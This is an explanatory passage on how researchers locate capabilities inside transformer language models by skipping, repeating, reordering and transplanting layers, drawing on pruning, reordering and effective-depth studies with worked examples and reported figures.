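# Locating a language model's capabilities by skipping, repeating and rerouting its layers

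## What would it mean for a capability to sit in a block of layers?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. The layers have nearly the same structure, but each has its own numerical weights. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the predictions, and any division of labour between, say, layer 5 and layer 25 emerges during training without anyone assigning it.

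Researchers look for that division by altering trained models. They skip layers, repeat them, reorder them or otherwise reroute the computation, all without retraining, and then compare test scores. If removing layers 10 to 14 ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves its other abilities intact, the claim that arithmetic "is in" those layers can still mean several things, some much harder to establish than others.

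### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes everything after that as a series of additions. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received.

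*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is the only channel between layers, so layer 20 can use what layer 3 computed only because layer 3's output is still part of the sum. What a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it.

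Write h(l) for the stream as it enters layer l, and f_l for everything layer l computes, attention and feed-forward together. Counting starts at 0. Then

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

and in a model with nine layers the final stream is

h(9) = h(0) + f_0(h(0)) + f_1(h(1)) + … + f_8(h(8)).

The model normalises this last vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

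Skipping layer 4 removes its term from the sum, so h(5) equals h(4), and the contributions of layers 0 to 3 remain. Layers 5 to 8 can still run because every layer takes and returns a vector of the same length, but their input is different, so their contributions change too. If layer 4 runs twice instead, its second contribution is f_4(h(4) + f_4(h(4))). This generally differs from the first because the layer's input now includes its own output.

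Ferrando and colleagues use a stripped-down two-layer model to show the routes that addition creates, and the same trick works for altered passes. Suppose layers A and B each do nothing but multiply by a matrix. The standard pass turns an input x into

x + Ax + Bx + BAx.

There are four routes here: past both layers (x), through A alone (Ax), through B alone (Bx), and through A and then B (BAx). Skipping A leaves two of them unchanged, x and Bx. Swapping the layers changes only the last term, from BAx to ABx. Repeating A keeps all four terms, doubles the weight on the two that pass through A, and adds two terms that the network did not compute in training, A²x and BA²x. A network without residual connections would compute only BAx, so removing A would destroy its only route.

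Real layers are not linear, and their terms don't separate this neatly. The addition explains why an altered model can produce something other than noise, but good output also requires a layer to be able to use a vector that normally goes to a different layer. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compares the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to the canvas or passes it on. The line can work without one painter only if the others share a way of understanding half-finished pictures. Experiments are needed to determine whether layers share a representation in a similar way.

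### Writing down a changed pass

An execution path is the list of layers a model actually runs, in order. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, define it as a sequence of layer numbers of any length, with the standard pass as the special case that runs each layer once in the trained order. Block (i, j) means layers i to j−1, so block (2, 7) consists of layers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. In the nine-layer model:

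| Change | Execution path |
|---|---|
| None (standard pass) | 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-8 |
| Skip layer 4 | 0-1-2-3-5-6-7-8 |
| Skip block (2, 7) | 0-1-7-8 |
| Swap layers 4 and 5 | 0-1-2-3-5-4-6-7-8 |
| Repeat block (3, 6) | 0-1-2-3-4-5-3-4-5-6-7-8 |

In the last row, the second run of layer 3 receives the output of layer 5. The model has the same weights, but it performs 12 layer runs instead of nine.

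A nine-layer model has 45 different blocks of neighbouring layers, and a 36-layer model has 666. That is few enough to try them all, as Westerhoff and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, after Ng reported in a blog post that running one block twice could raise accuracy. There are many more possible paths if layers can be freely skipped, repeated or reordered. Nine layers can run in 362,880 different orders even if each must run exactly once. Searches over many paths therefore rely on probe tasks, which are short tests that a program can score.

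The logit lens reads a prediction from a middle layer by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding to that layer's residual stream. For layer 4, this is equivalent to running layers 0 to 4 and skipping the rest. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so a layer may hold a useful prediction even when the reading is nonsensical.

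### Capabilities and scores

These experiments produce scores, but people want to use them to make claims about capabilities. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour that stays clearly above a baseline, on average, across many similar questions and prompts, and that survives small changes of wording. It distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire. This distinction is particularly relevant to repeated layers because repeating a layer adds no weights. If the repeat really improves a model's arithmetic, the model already had the means to do better.

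A benchmark stands in for such a capability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong for writing "forty-two" if the scoring program accepts only "42". Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviewed, 21.1% required output formats that can themselves be difficult for models.

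Altering layers makes this problem worse, because it can disturb or repair the format of the answers without changing the reasoning. Westerhoff and colleagues found this when they reproduced an earlier result. A small trained network chose a path through the layers for each question, and scores rose, but the whole gain came from repairing the format of the answers. When the prompt already fixed the format, the network's first choice was the standard pass on every model they tested.

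Individual questions are even less reliable evidence. A wrong answer can come from ambiguous wording, a parsing error or accidental instability in the model's output, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failure as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Showing that a block matters for arithmetic, rather than just for one arithmetic test, requires several kinds of arithmetic question in several phrasings, and a separate check that the altered model can still write down an answer.

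### Sensitive, selective, self-contained

Suppose the scores are sound, and skipping some block does lower arithmetic. There are three claims one might now make.

The weakest claim is that the block is *sensitive* for arithmetic, meaning that altering it changes the arithmetic score. This claim predicts that the effect will recur on new arithmetic questions, but it implies nothing about other abilities. For example, a block that the model needs to tell tokens apart would be sensitive for arithmetic, translation and spelling.

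The block is *selective* if altering it changes arithmetic much more than it changes other abilities. Recall, grammar and other abilities should stay near their usual level under the same alteration, and not merely because their tests are easier.

A *self-contained* block carries out the arithmetic by itself, given suitable input. It should therefore also work in another setting, provided it receives the right kind of vector and something there can use its output. Changes elsewhere in the model should not impair the arithmetic as long as they preserve the block's input and the model's ability to use its output.

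The stronger of these claims don't always imply the weaker ones. If a model has two blocks that can each perform the task, skipping either one may leave the score unchanged, so even a perfectly self-contained block can look as though it doesn't matter.

### Dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced the problem of inferring what parts of the brain do from what patients lose after an injury. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) borrows their methods, damaging parts of a model and classifying the language breakdown that follows.

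Neuropsychologists' basic unit of evidence is the dissociation. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) defines a single dissociation as a case where damage to region A disrupts function X but spares function Y. This is weak evidence that X depends specifically on A, because X may simply be the harder task. An injury that slightly impairs everything can then produce a measurable deficit only in X.

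The remedy is to also find the reverse case, where damage to region B disrupts Y and spares X. Damasceno credits this idea, the double dissociation, to Teuber, and says Weiskrantz, Kinsbourne and Shallice later developed it. In the textbook example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* recounts, patients with lesions in Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while those with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

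Transferred to layers, the pattern looks like this. The numbers are invented.

| Invented example | Arithmetic correct | Recall correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pass | 80% | 82% |
| Skip block A | 31% | 79% |
| Skip block B | 77% | 38% |

Skipping block A lowers arithmetic by 49 points and recall by 3, which suggests that block A is selective for arithmetic. That row alone would also fit a model whose arithmetic is fragile and drops when any block is skipped. The row for block B rules this out, because skipping block B lowers arithmetic by only 3 points and recall by 44. If skipping block B had instead left arithmetic at 35% and recall at 80%, fragile arithmetic would be the better explanation.

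So a double dissociation is good evidence of selectivity, but it doesn't show that either block is self-contained. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites work in which distributed systems without separate modules produce double dissociations.

Researchers also need to establish what the block is selective for. Damasceno describes a region of the left parietal lobe that plays a part in assembling a chair, telling left from right, subtracting 6 from 11 and understanding the phrase "the father's brother". According to Damasceno, these tasks all involve spatial reasoning. A researcher who tested only subtraction and word lists would have found a clean dissociation and concluded that the region was for arithmetic. The same mistake can happen with layers, and the only way to avoid it is to test a wide enough range of tasks.

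### What each operation can test

*Skipping* a block tests whether the model needs it for a task. If the score drops, the block normally contributes something useful, either directly or to later layers. If the score doesn't change, the model can do the task as well without the block, possibly because other layers make up for the loss.

*Repeating* a block tests whether more of the same computation helps. If the score rises, the block may be performing a step that can usefully continue, such as refining a rough answer. A fall in score is harder to interpret, because a block that does an essential job once, like converting the stream from one form into another, might ruin the stream by running again.

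*Reordering* tests whether the sequence of layers matters. Layer 6 normally receives the output of layer 5. Sun and colleagues ask what happens if it receives the output of layer 4 instead, and layer 5 runs afterwards. In the two-matrix example, a swap changed only the term that passes through both layers. If the model can still do a task after the swap, the task depends little on one of those layers building on the other.

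None of these can show that a block is self-contained, because the block stays in its original model and prompt. To test this, researchers use *transplants*, copying a block's output from one prompt into another or moving the block itself into a different model.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tried both removal and transplant and got different results. They studied hybrid models, in which a few layers use ordinary attention and most use a form that needs less compute and compresses the past into a fixed-size state. The prompt contained a small dictionary of eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and a question about one of them. In the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B, they switched off the attention part of layers 16 to 18 and left the feed-forward parts running. Accuracy stayed at 1.00, so the removal test alone would have ruled out this block.

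Then they took the block's output at the final position of a prompt that asked about one key and inserted it into a prompt that asked about another. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model answered the question from the first prompt. The block had been determining which entry to look up, and when it was removed, later attention layers recovered the answer. The removal test had also shown a sign of the block's role, because the model's margin in favour of the right answer fell by half, though the answer never changed.

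Layers 0 to 2 gave the opposite result. Silencing them cut accuracy to 0.01, and transplanting their output at the final position redirected nothing. The model needs those layers to keep track of which token is which, but they don't select the target.

Zeng and colleagues also replaced the corresponding blocks of Granite-4.0-H, a model from another family, with those from Qwen3.5-9B. Retrieval accuracy returned to between 0.92 and 0.94 with no change to either model's weights. The block is therefore close to fully self-contained for one step of retrieval, the choice of target. It does not perform retrieval as a whole, because the lookup happens in the ordinary attention layer that follows.

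The condition "given suitable input" can also decide the outcome. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) moved layers from a donor model trained on simple English stories into models trained on computer code, and measured how well the internal vectors predicted recordings of human brain activity. When the code models received all twelve donor layers but kept their own token vectors, the correlation stayed near 0.07 in three models and fell to −0.01 in the fourth, compared with 0.114 in the donor. When they also received the donor's token and position vectors, its first four layers were enough to match the donor's correlation. English token vectors without the matching layers didn't reproduce the effect.

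As with other interventions, a transplant can change a model's score without changing the capability being tested. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied individual weight matrices, rather than whole blocks, between two related models, Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, and tested the results on 50 mathematics questions. Their most striking result was a doubling of accuracy, from 6% to 12%, in the best of several settings with output capped at 32 tokens. That is three more correct answers, and the cap leaves hardly any room for a step-by-step solution. The donor scored 8% under the same cap, so the recipient gained something other than a copy of the donor's skill, perhaps only a habit of stating the answer sooner. Their result at 128 tokens is more persuasive, because the recipient rose from 16% to 26% and stayed below the donor's 30%.

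## What happens when layers are left out?

Researchers were skipping layers in image classifiers before transformers existed. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared two kinds of classifier. In VGG, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, and deleting any one of its 15 layers reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The other was a residual network of 54 modules, each of which adds its result to its input, as a transformer layer does. Deleting a single module usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few that reduce the image's resolution lowered accuracy modestly.

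### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues explained the difference by counting routes from input to output. The earlier two-matrix example had four, because a signal could go through or around each layer. Each added module doubles the number, so n modules give 2ⁿ routes. Deleting one module breaks the half of the routes that run through it and leaves the rest intact. VGG has only one route, so deleting any layer breaks it.

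Short routes are likelier to survive a deletion than long ones. If d of the n modules go, the share of routes of length x that remains is

C(n−d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Deleting 10 modules out of 54 leaves 34% of the routes that run through 5 modules, 1.5% of those that run through 17, and about 0.04% of those that run through 27.

This would explain the small losses if the network relies mainly on short routes. Veit and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, flows through routes of each length. Nearly all of it came through routes of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all routes. They then trained a new network with 23 of the 54 modules switched on at each step, so that it learned only from short routes. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10%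 for the ordinary network.

They concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a collection of shallow networks whose answers are added together, so that removing a few of them does little harm. Error did rise smoothly as they deleted more modules, as one would expect from an ensemble. But it reached about 20% after ten deletions, roughly three times the intact network's rate, and twenty deletions severely reduced performance. The counting argument also does not account for the possibility that later modules may be unable to use the signal that reaches them by an open route.

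In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021), Phang, Liu and Bowman fine-tuned three small transformers, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, training each one further on a single task at a time. They then removed the top layers and passed a middle layer's vector straight to the part of the model that produces the answer. Without its top four layers, RoBERTa still scored 95.5 on Yelp reviews, down from 96.1, but ELECTRA did extremely badly after losing almost any number of layers. All three models have residual connections, which provide short routes around layers, so these connections can't explain the difference. Phang and colleagues suspect it comes from the original training, in which ELECTRA learned to spot words that had been replaced and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing ones.

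In RoBERTa they also skipped every possible span of neighbouring layers, without retraining. Skipping one layer often made little or no difference. The main exception was the first layer, and skipping it alone badly hurt performance on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are) and Cosmos QA (reading comprehension that requires common sense). Skipping longer spans did more damage, though how much more depended on the task. Scores on MNLI and RTE, which test whether one sentence follows from another, dropped heavily once more than two middle layers were skipped. Scores on SST-2, which tests whether a film review is positive, held up until three or four were skipped.

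### Pruning large models

Permanently removing layers that a model can do without makes it smaller and faster. This is called layer pruning, or depth pruning, and by 2024 it had become the main source of evidence about skipping layers in large language models.

Someone has to choose which layers to remove. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed a score called Block Influence, which measures how much a layer turns the residual stream. With h(l) again for the stream entering layer l:

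BI(l) = 1 − mean of [ h(l) · h(l+1) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖) ]

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean runs over all tokens in a sample of text. If a layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream and one fifth as long, the cosine similarity is about 0.98 and the Block Influence about 0.02. A layer that only doubled the length of the stream would score exactly 0. The score therefore measures how much a layer changes the stream's direction, but not whether later layers depend on that change.

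Men and colleagues ran each model on a sample of books, ranked its layers by Block Influence and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. They removed 9 of the 32 layers in Llama2-7B. Its accuracy on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, fell only slightly, from 45.4% to 44.0%, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.67.

They also pruned a compressed version of Llama2-7B step by step and recorded its perplexity and MMLU score. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

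| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.17% |
| 28 | 10.24 | 41.62% |
| 24 | 22.29 | 41.68% |
| 23 | 40.78 | 43.35% |

With 23 layers, the model answered slightly more exam questions correctly than with all 32, but its perplexity was five times as high. To answer an exam question correctly, the model only has to score the correct option above three others. Perplexity and fluent writing both depend on the probability it gives to every token of a text.

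Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed a single block of neighbouring layers instead of scattered ones. For each block length n, they compared the residual stream entering a layer with the residual stream n layers later, at the last token of a text, and chose the block with the smallest angle between the two. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary web text, a step they called "healing", to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the removed block.

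As more layers were removed, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat, then fell abruptly to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family. After healing, next-token loss, the quantity that training minimises, rose slowly and steadily, even at the points where MMLU accuracy dropped.

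Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler method, removing the deepest layers except the last. After healing, this model did about as well as one pruned by the more careful method, but without healing its accuracy soon fell to near-random. Part of the robustness therefore comes from healing rather than from the original model. They inferred that either training fails to make proper use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge. They already had reason to doubt that the deep layers were useless, because accuracy on the GSM8K math problems began to fall as soon as they began removing layers.

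### What later work revised

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed 25% of the layers from several models, then tried to restore the lost abilities by fine-tuning what remained on answers written by the intact model. This recovered up to 90% of the original performance on multiple-choice and similar tests, but mostly less than 65% on tasks where the model must write out a solution or a summary.

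They then retrained all the weights on GSM8K's own training questions to give the pruned models the best chance of recovery. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below the unpruned model's 79.3%, and Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning. A pruned model might fail here only because it can no longer write a long, orderly solution. To rule that out, Shrestha and colleagues asked for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially, so the removal damaged the arithmetic itself. These experiments used modest amounts of data and computing power, and they do not show that recovery is impossible.

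Another assumption behind the 2024 work was that some layers are simply redundant and that a good score will find them. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, tested this by pruning the same models either to keep perplexity low on web text or to preserve the model's preference for the right answer on commonsense questions. The layers removed depended on the goal. Pruning for perplexity mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and later part of the stack, while pruning for commonsense answers removed layers scattered more widely.

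Researchers removed seven layers from Qwen3-8B one at a time, always taking the layer whose loss hurt the chosen goal least. Average perplexity on three text collections rose from 16 to 23 when the goal was low perplexity, and to 994 when the goal was correct commonsense answers. The second model could barely predict text, yet it still averaged 61% on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 74% for the full model. A claim that a layer is redundant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and the score.

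### Following the damage through the stack

Pruning experiments compare scores at the end of the network. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) instead examined which later layers change their behaviour when an earlier one is missing. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran most tests on ten GSM8K problems.

They first ran a problem through the model normally and recorded the residual stream at every layer. Then they ran the same text again with one layer, s, skipped. Write h for the stream in the normal run and g for the stream in the altered run. Each later layer l adds h(l+1) − h(l) in the first case and g(l+1) − g(l) in the second. The effect of skipping s on layer l is the relative difference between these two updates:

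‖ [h(l+1) − h(l)] − [g(l+1) − g(l)] ‖ / ‖ h(l+1) − h(l) ‖

A value of 0 means layer l adds exactly what it would have added anyway. A value of 1 means the change is as large as the layer's normal update. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and problems, because a layer might matter only on the rare occasions when a calculation requires it. The measure can therefore reveal occasional dependence, but it provides little information about typical tokens.

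Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect on them. But skipping a late layer changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers seem to make separate adjustments to the prediction, without building much on one another.

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on later tokens. The later tokens still went through every layer, so any effect had to reach them through attention.

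In this test, skipping layers in the second half had hardly any effect, except for a few special layers at the very top. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because a layer's output can reach other tokens only through the attention of the layers above it, and the last layer has none above it. But a layer just past the middle of an 80-layer stack still has dozens of layers above it, so this constraint alone doesn't explain the sharp fall around the middle. Logit lens readings also began to converge on the model's final prediction at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the first half gathers and combines information that later tokens will use, and the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

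However, the text in this experiment was fixed in advance. When a model writes its own text, each prediction becomes the next input, so a late layer that changes the chosen word also changes the input to every later prediction. A late layer can therefore have little influence through attention and still greatly affect a written solution.

The pattern recurred in the other Llama 3.1 models and, less strongly, in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers seemed to work independently and accumulate information in the stream. The model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40, and much of the transfer happened in a single layer.

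Transformers trained on protein sequences show a similar division. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 26 such models from seven families. Some of these models don't read from left to right, so they have no "later" tokens. For those, the researchers hid 15% of the sequence, skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect on hidden tokens elsewhere. Late layers again had little influence on other positions, and in most families the contrast between early and late layers grew with model size. The exception was ESM3, which was trained on protein structure and function as well as sequence. Skipping layers in its first half produced the smallest changes.

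### Do harder problems use more depth?

A transformer has no way to return to an earlier layer, so a calculation that needs the result of another must happen further up the stack or at a later token. One might therefore expect harder problems to make more use of the upper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = (sum of l × e(l)) / (sum of e(l))

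The score is the average layer number, with each layer l weighted by e(l), the effect that skipping it has on later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and layer 10 mattered three times as much, the score would be 15. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of factual steps a question required, in tests with 20 examples of each kind.

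They also erased individual tokens by replacing their vectors at a given layer with an uninformative average. When Llama 3.1 8B computed a sum with several steps, all the numbers remained important until about the middle layer, then stopped mattering at about the same point. A model that worked through the steps in order would need the later numbers until a deeper layer than the earlier ones.

The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss any extra computation the upper layers did on the current token when a problem was hard. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) used a wider set of measures, including the effect of skips on the output, and reached a similar result. Effective depth was much the same for everyday commonsense questions, grade-school mathematics and high-school competition problems. Models trained to write long chains of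 reasoning used no more of their depth than the models they were built from. Presumably they get their extra steps by writing more tokens, each of which gets its own pass through the layers.

This may have more to do with how current models learn than with a limit of the architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, the models used more layers for the later steps of a calculation, but fine-tuning an existing Llama model made only a marginal difference. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found some adaptive use of depth on a relational reasoning task. The evidence was clearest in models trained with fewer constraints, which used more layers to combine information and reached plausible answers earlier when the task was easy.

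### Small losses and idle layers

Skipping layers is most useful for mapping how a model depends on depth overall. Removing the first or last layers usually does the most harm. In Llama2-7B, for example, Men and colleagues found that removing the last layer alone raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Almost all of the increase came from losing the layer's feed-forward part, since removing only its attention raised perplexity to just 7.65. The layers that can be removed with little harm tend to lie between the middle and the end.

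Those layers are not necessarily idle, even when the stream looks nearly the same before and after them, because addition alone produces much of that similarity. If every layer added a unit vector at right angles to everything already in the stream, the stream would have length √l after l additions, and the next layer's input and output would have a cosine similarity of √(l/(l+1)). The Block Influence would fall from 0.29 after one addition to 0.016 after thirty, although every layer contributed equally and none repeated another.

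Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, applied the same idea to a whole model. Their measure estimates how many distinguishable states the stream passes through. It ranges from 1, if all layers look alike, to the number of layers, if all are unrelated. For the imaginary model with L layers, it equals 2L/(L+1), which is always below 2. Among real models with 7 billion or more parameters and 32 to 64 layers, it ranged from 1.15 to 2.30. Most fell below the imaginary model's value, largely because the updates of different layers overlap. They warn against interpreting these low values as unused depth.

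Tests of the output are a better guide than similarity when choosing a layer to remove. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared selection methods on Qwen3-8B. Removing layer 7, selected by a similarity measure, raised perplexity by 9.6%. Removing layer 17, selected by exchanging pairs of layers and measuring the change in the model's predictions, raised it by only 2.5%.

Even when directly skipping a layer causes almost no loss, the result doesn't show what the layer does, because later layers may compensate for its absence. Kim and colleagues point out that removing one layer changes the input to all the layers after it, so the damage from removing two groups of layers generally differs from the sum of the damage from removing each group alone. Removing both groups can therefore cause damage even if removing either one is harmless.

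## Does the order of the layers matter?

Unlike skipping, reordering keeps every layer running and changes only the inputs, so it is a more direct test of whether one layer depends on another having run first. If the stream h enters two neighbouring layers A and B, the standard pass produces

h + f_A(h) + f_B(h + f_A(h))

and the swapped pass produces

h + f_B(h) + f_A(h + f_B(h)).

The two results are close if each layer adds roughly the same vector whether or not the other has already run.

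### Rearranging the middle of the stack

Sun and colleagues tested many rearrangements, mainly on Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads a whole text at once instead of from left to right. In the main experiments, they left Llama2's weights unchanged. They fine-tuned BERT for each task as usual, so its weights could adapt to the rearranged layers.

Sun and colleagues tested Llama2 on five benchmarks: ARC (science exam questions), HellaSwag (commonsense), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), LAMBADA (word prediction) and GSM8K (math problems). They rescaled each score so that 0 matched guessing and 1 matched the intact model, then took the median. They tested BERT on tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark.

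On LAMBADA, Llama2-7B coped fairly well with the loss of any one layer, or a swap of any two neighbours, except among the first and last few layers. Sun and colleagues then kept some layers at each end in place and altered everything between them, making the altered stretch longer step by step. In a nine-layer model with two layers kept at each end, the changes would look like this:

| Change | Execution path |
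|---|---|
| Skip | 0-1-7-8 |
| Reverse | 0-1-6-5-4-3-2-7-8 |
| Shuffle (one example) | 0-1-4-2-6-3-5-7-8 |
| Copy the centre layer | 0-1-4-4-4-4-4-7-8 |
| Parallel | 0-1-(average of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6)-7-8 |
| Looped parallel | as above, with the averaged step run three times |

In the parallel version, all the middle layers receive the same input and the model passes on the average of their outputs.

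Looped parallel did the least damage on both models, and shuffling did only slightly more. Reversing was somewhat worse, followed by parallel and then skipping. Copying the centre layer did by far the most damage, soon reducing scores to the level of guessing.

Shuffling or reversing the middle layers did less harm than skipping them, so these layers must contribute something useful even in the wrong place. Some order still helps, since shuffling did less harm than reversing. This may be because a random shuffle leaves half of all pairs of layers in their trained order on average, while a reversal leaves none.

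The advantage of looping is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have done their part, like a painter who adds wheels only once there is a car on the canvas. But averaging also shrinks every contribution. With M layers in parallel, the output is

h + (1/M) × (sum of f_l(h) over the M layers)

so ten layers each add a tenth of what they would otherwise add. Looping makes up for this. The best number of loops rose roughly in proportion to M, as one would expect if looping mostly restored the lost size.

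Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, avoided the shrinkage by adding the parallel outputs instead of averaging them. They measured the perplexity of Llama 2 7B, which is 6.2 for the unmodified model. Running ten layers between 17 and 27 in parallel raised it to 9.3, and shuffling ten layers between 15 and 25 raised it to 9.1. When they instead ran only neighbouring pairs in parallel and kept the pairs in order, they could include every layer from 4 to 29 and again reach only 9.1. So the exact order of close neighbours matters much less than the broad order of the stack, although a rise of nearly half in perplexity is still a substantial loss.

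Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did more harm than skipping them, so the repeated additions must be damaging. Sun and colleagues compared the residual streams in the two cases and found that, after a skip, the pattern of similarity between layers resembled that of the intact model. With copies, the stream drifted further from its earlier states at each repetition, and its variance grew sharply in the last two layers. The final layers therefore received vectors unlike those in training. The experiment rules out the simplest form of redundancy, in which the middle layers all compute the same function, because replacing them with copies of one would then have changed nothing. Repeating a block of several different layers is a much milder change, because it leaves every layer in the path.

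Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order, so tolerance of reordering varies even among language models of similar size.

### Arithmetic and common sense

The rearrangements hurt some tasks more than others. Scores on GSM8K and ARC declined fastest under most of them, including skipping layers, reversing them and running them in parallel, while scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande declined more slowly. When the middle layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every test except GSM8K. Sun and colleagues concluded that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than "semantic" tasks do.

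In one of the paper's examples, the problem asked for the total cost of three sets of clothes. With a few middle layers run in parallel, Llama2-7B still wrote down the right multiplications but got the results wrong, giving 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50, and 42 × 3 as 142 instead of 126. This fits the idea that a calculation needs certain layers to run in sequence, but it is a single example.

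GSM8K may be fragile for other reasons. It requires a written solution, whereas HellaSwag and WinoGrande are multiple-choice. This difference can't explain the decline on ARC, which is also multiple-choice, but ARC and GSM8K may both be harder for the model. To show that order matters specifically for reasoning, one would also want a rearrangement that harms HellaSwag but spares GSM8K, which would complete a double dissociation.

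### Swapping neighbours

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested smaller changes at every depth. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they either deleted one layer or swapped it with the next, then compared the altered model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens of text.

The altered models rated the same token most likely as the intact model did in 72% to 95% of cases. This range evidently excludes changes to the first layer, since deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, which Lad and colleagues take as a sign that some of the layers' operations can run in either order.

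These figures describe one prediction at a time. Even at 95% agreement, the model would choose a different token about five times in every 100, and in a long calculation a single different token can change the answer.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages, based on these results and other measurements on up to 16 models from five families.

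In the earliest stage, which they call *detokenization*, the model assembles fragments into words and names. Besides the damage from altering the first layer, the main evidence is that attention in early layers falls mostly on the last few tokens and reaches further back in deeper layers. They also found an attention head (one of the units that make up a layer's attention part) in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the first fragments of words such as "shenanigans" to the last fragment. It did not do this for unrelated tokens.

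During *feature engineering*, the model computes properties such as the meaning of a word in its context. Lad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's vectors to tell whether a word like "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Where accuracy peaked, logit lens predictions were still spread over many tokens, so the information was present well before the predictions converged on a next token.

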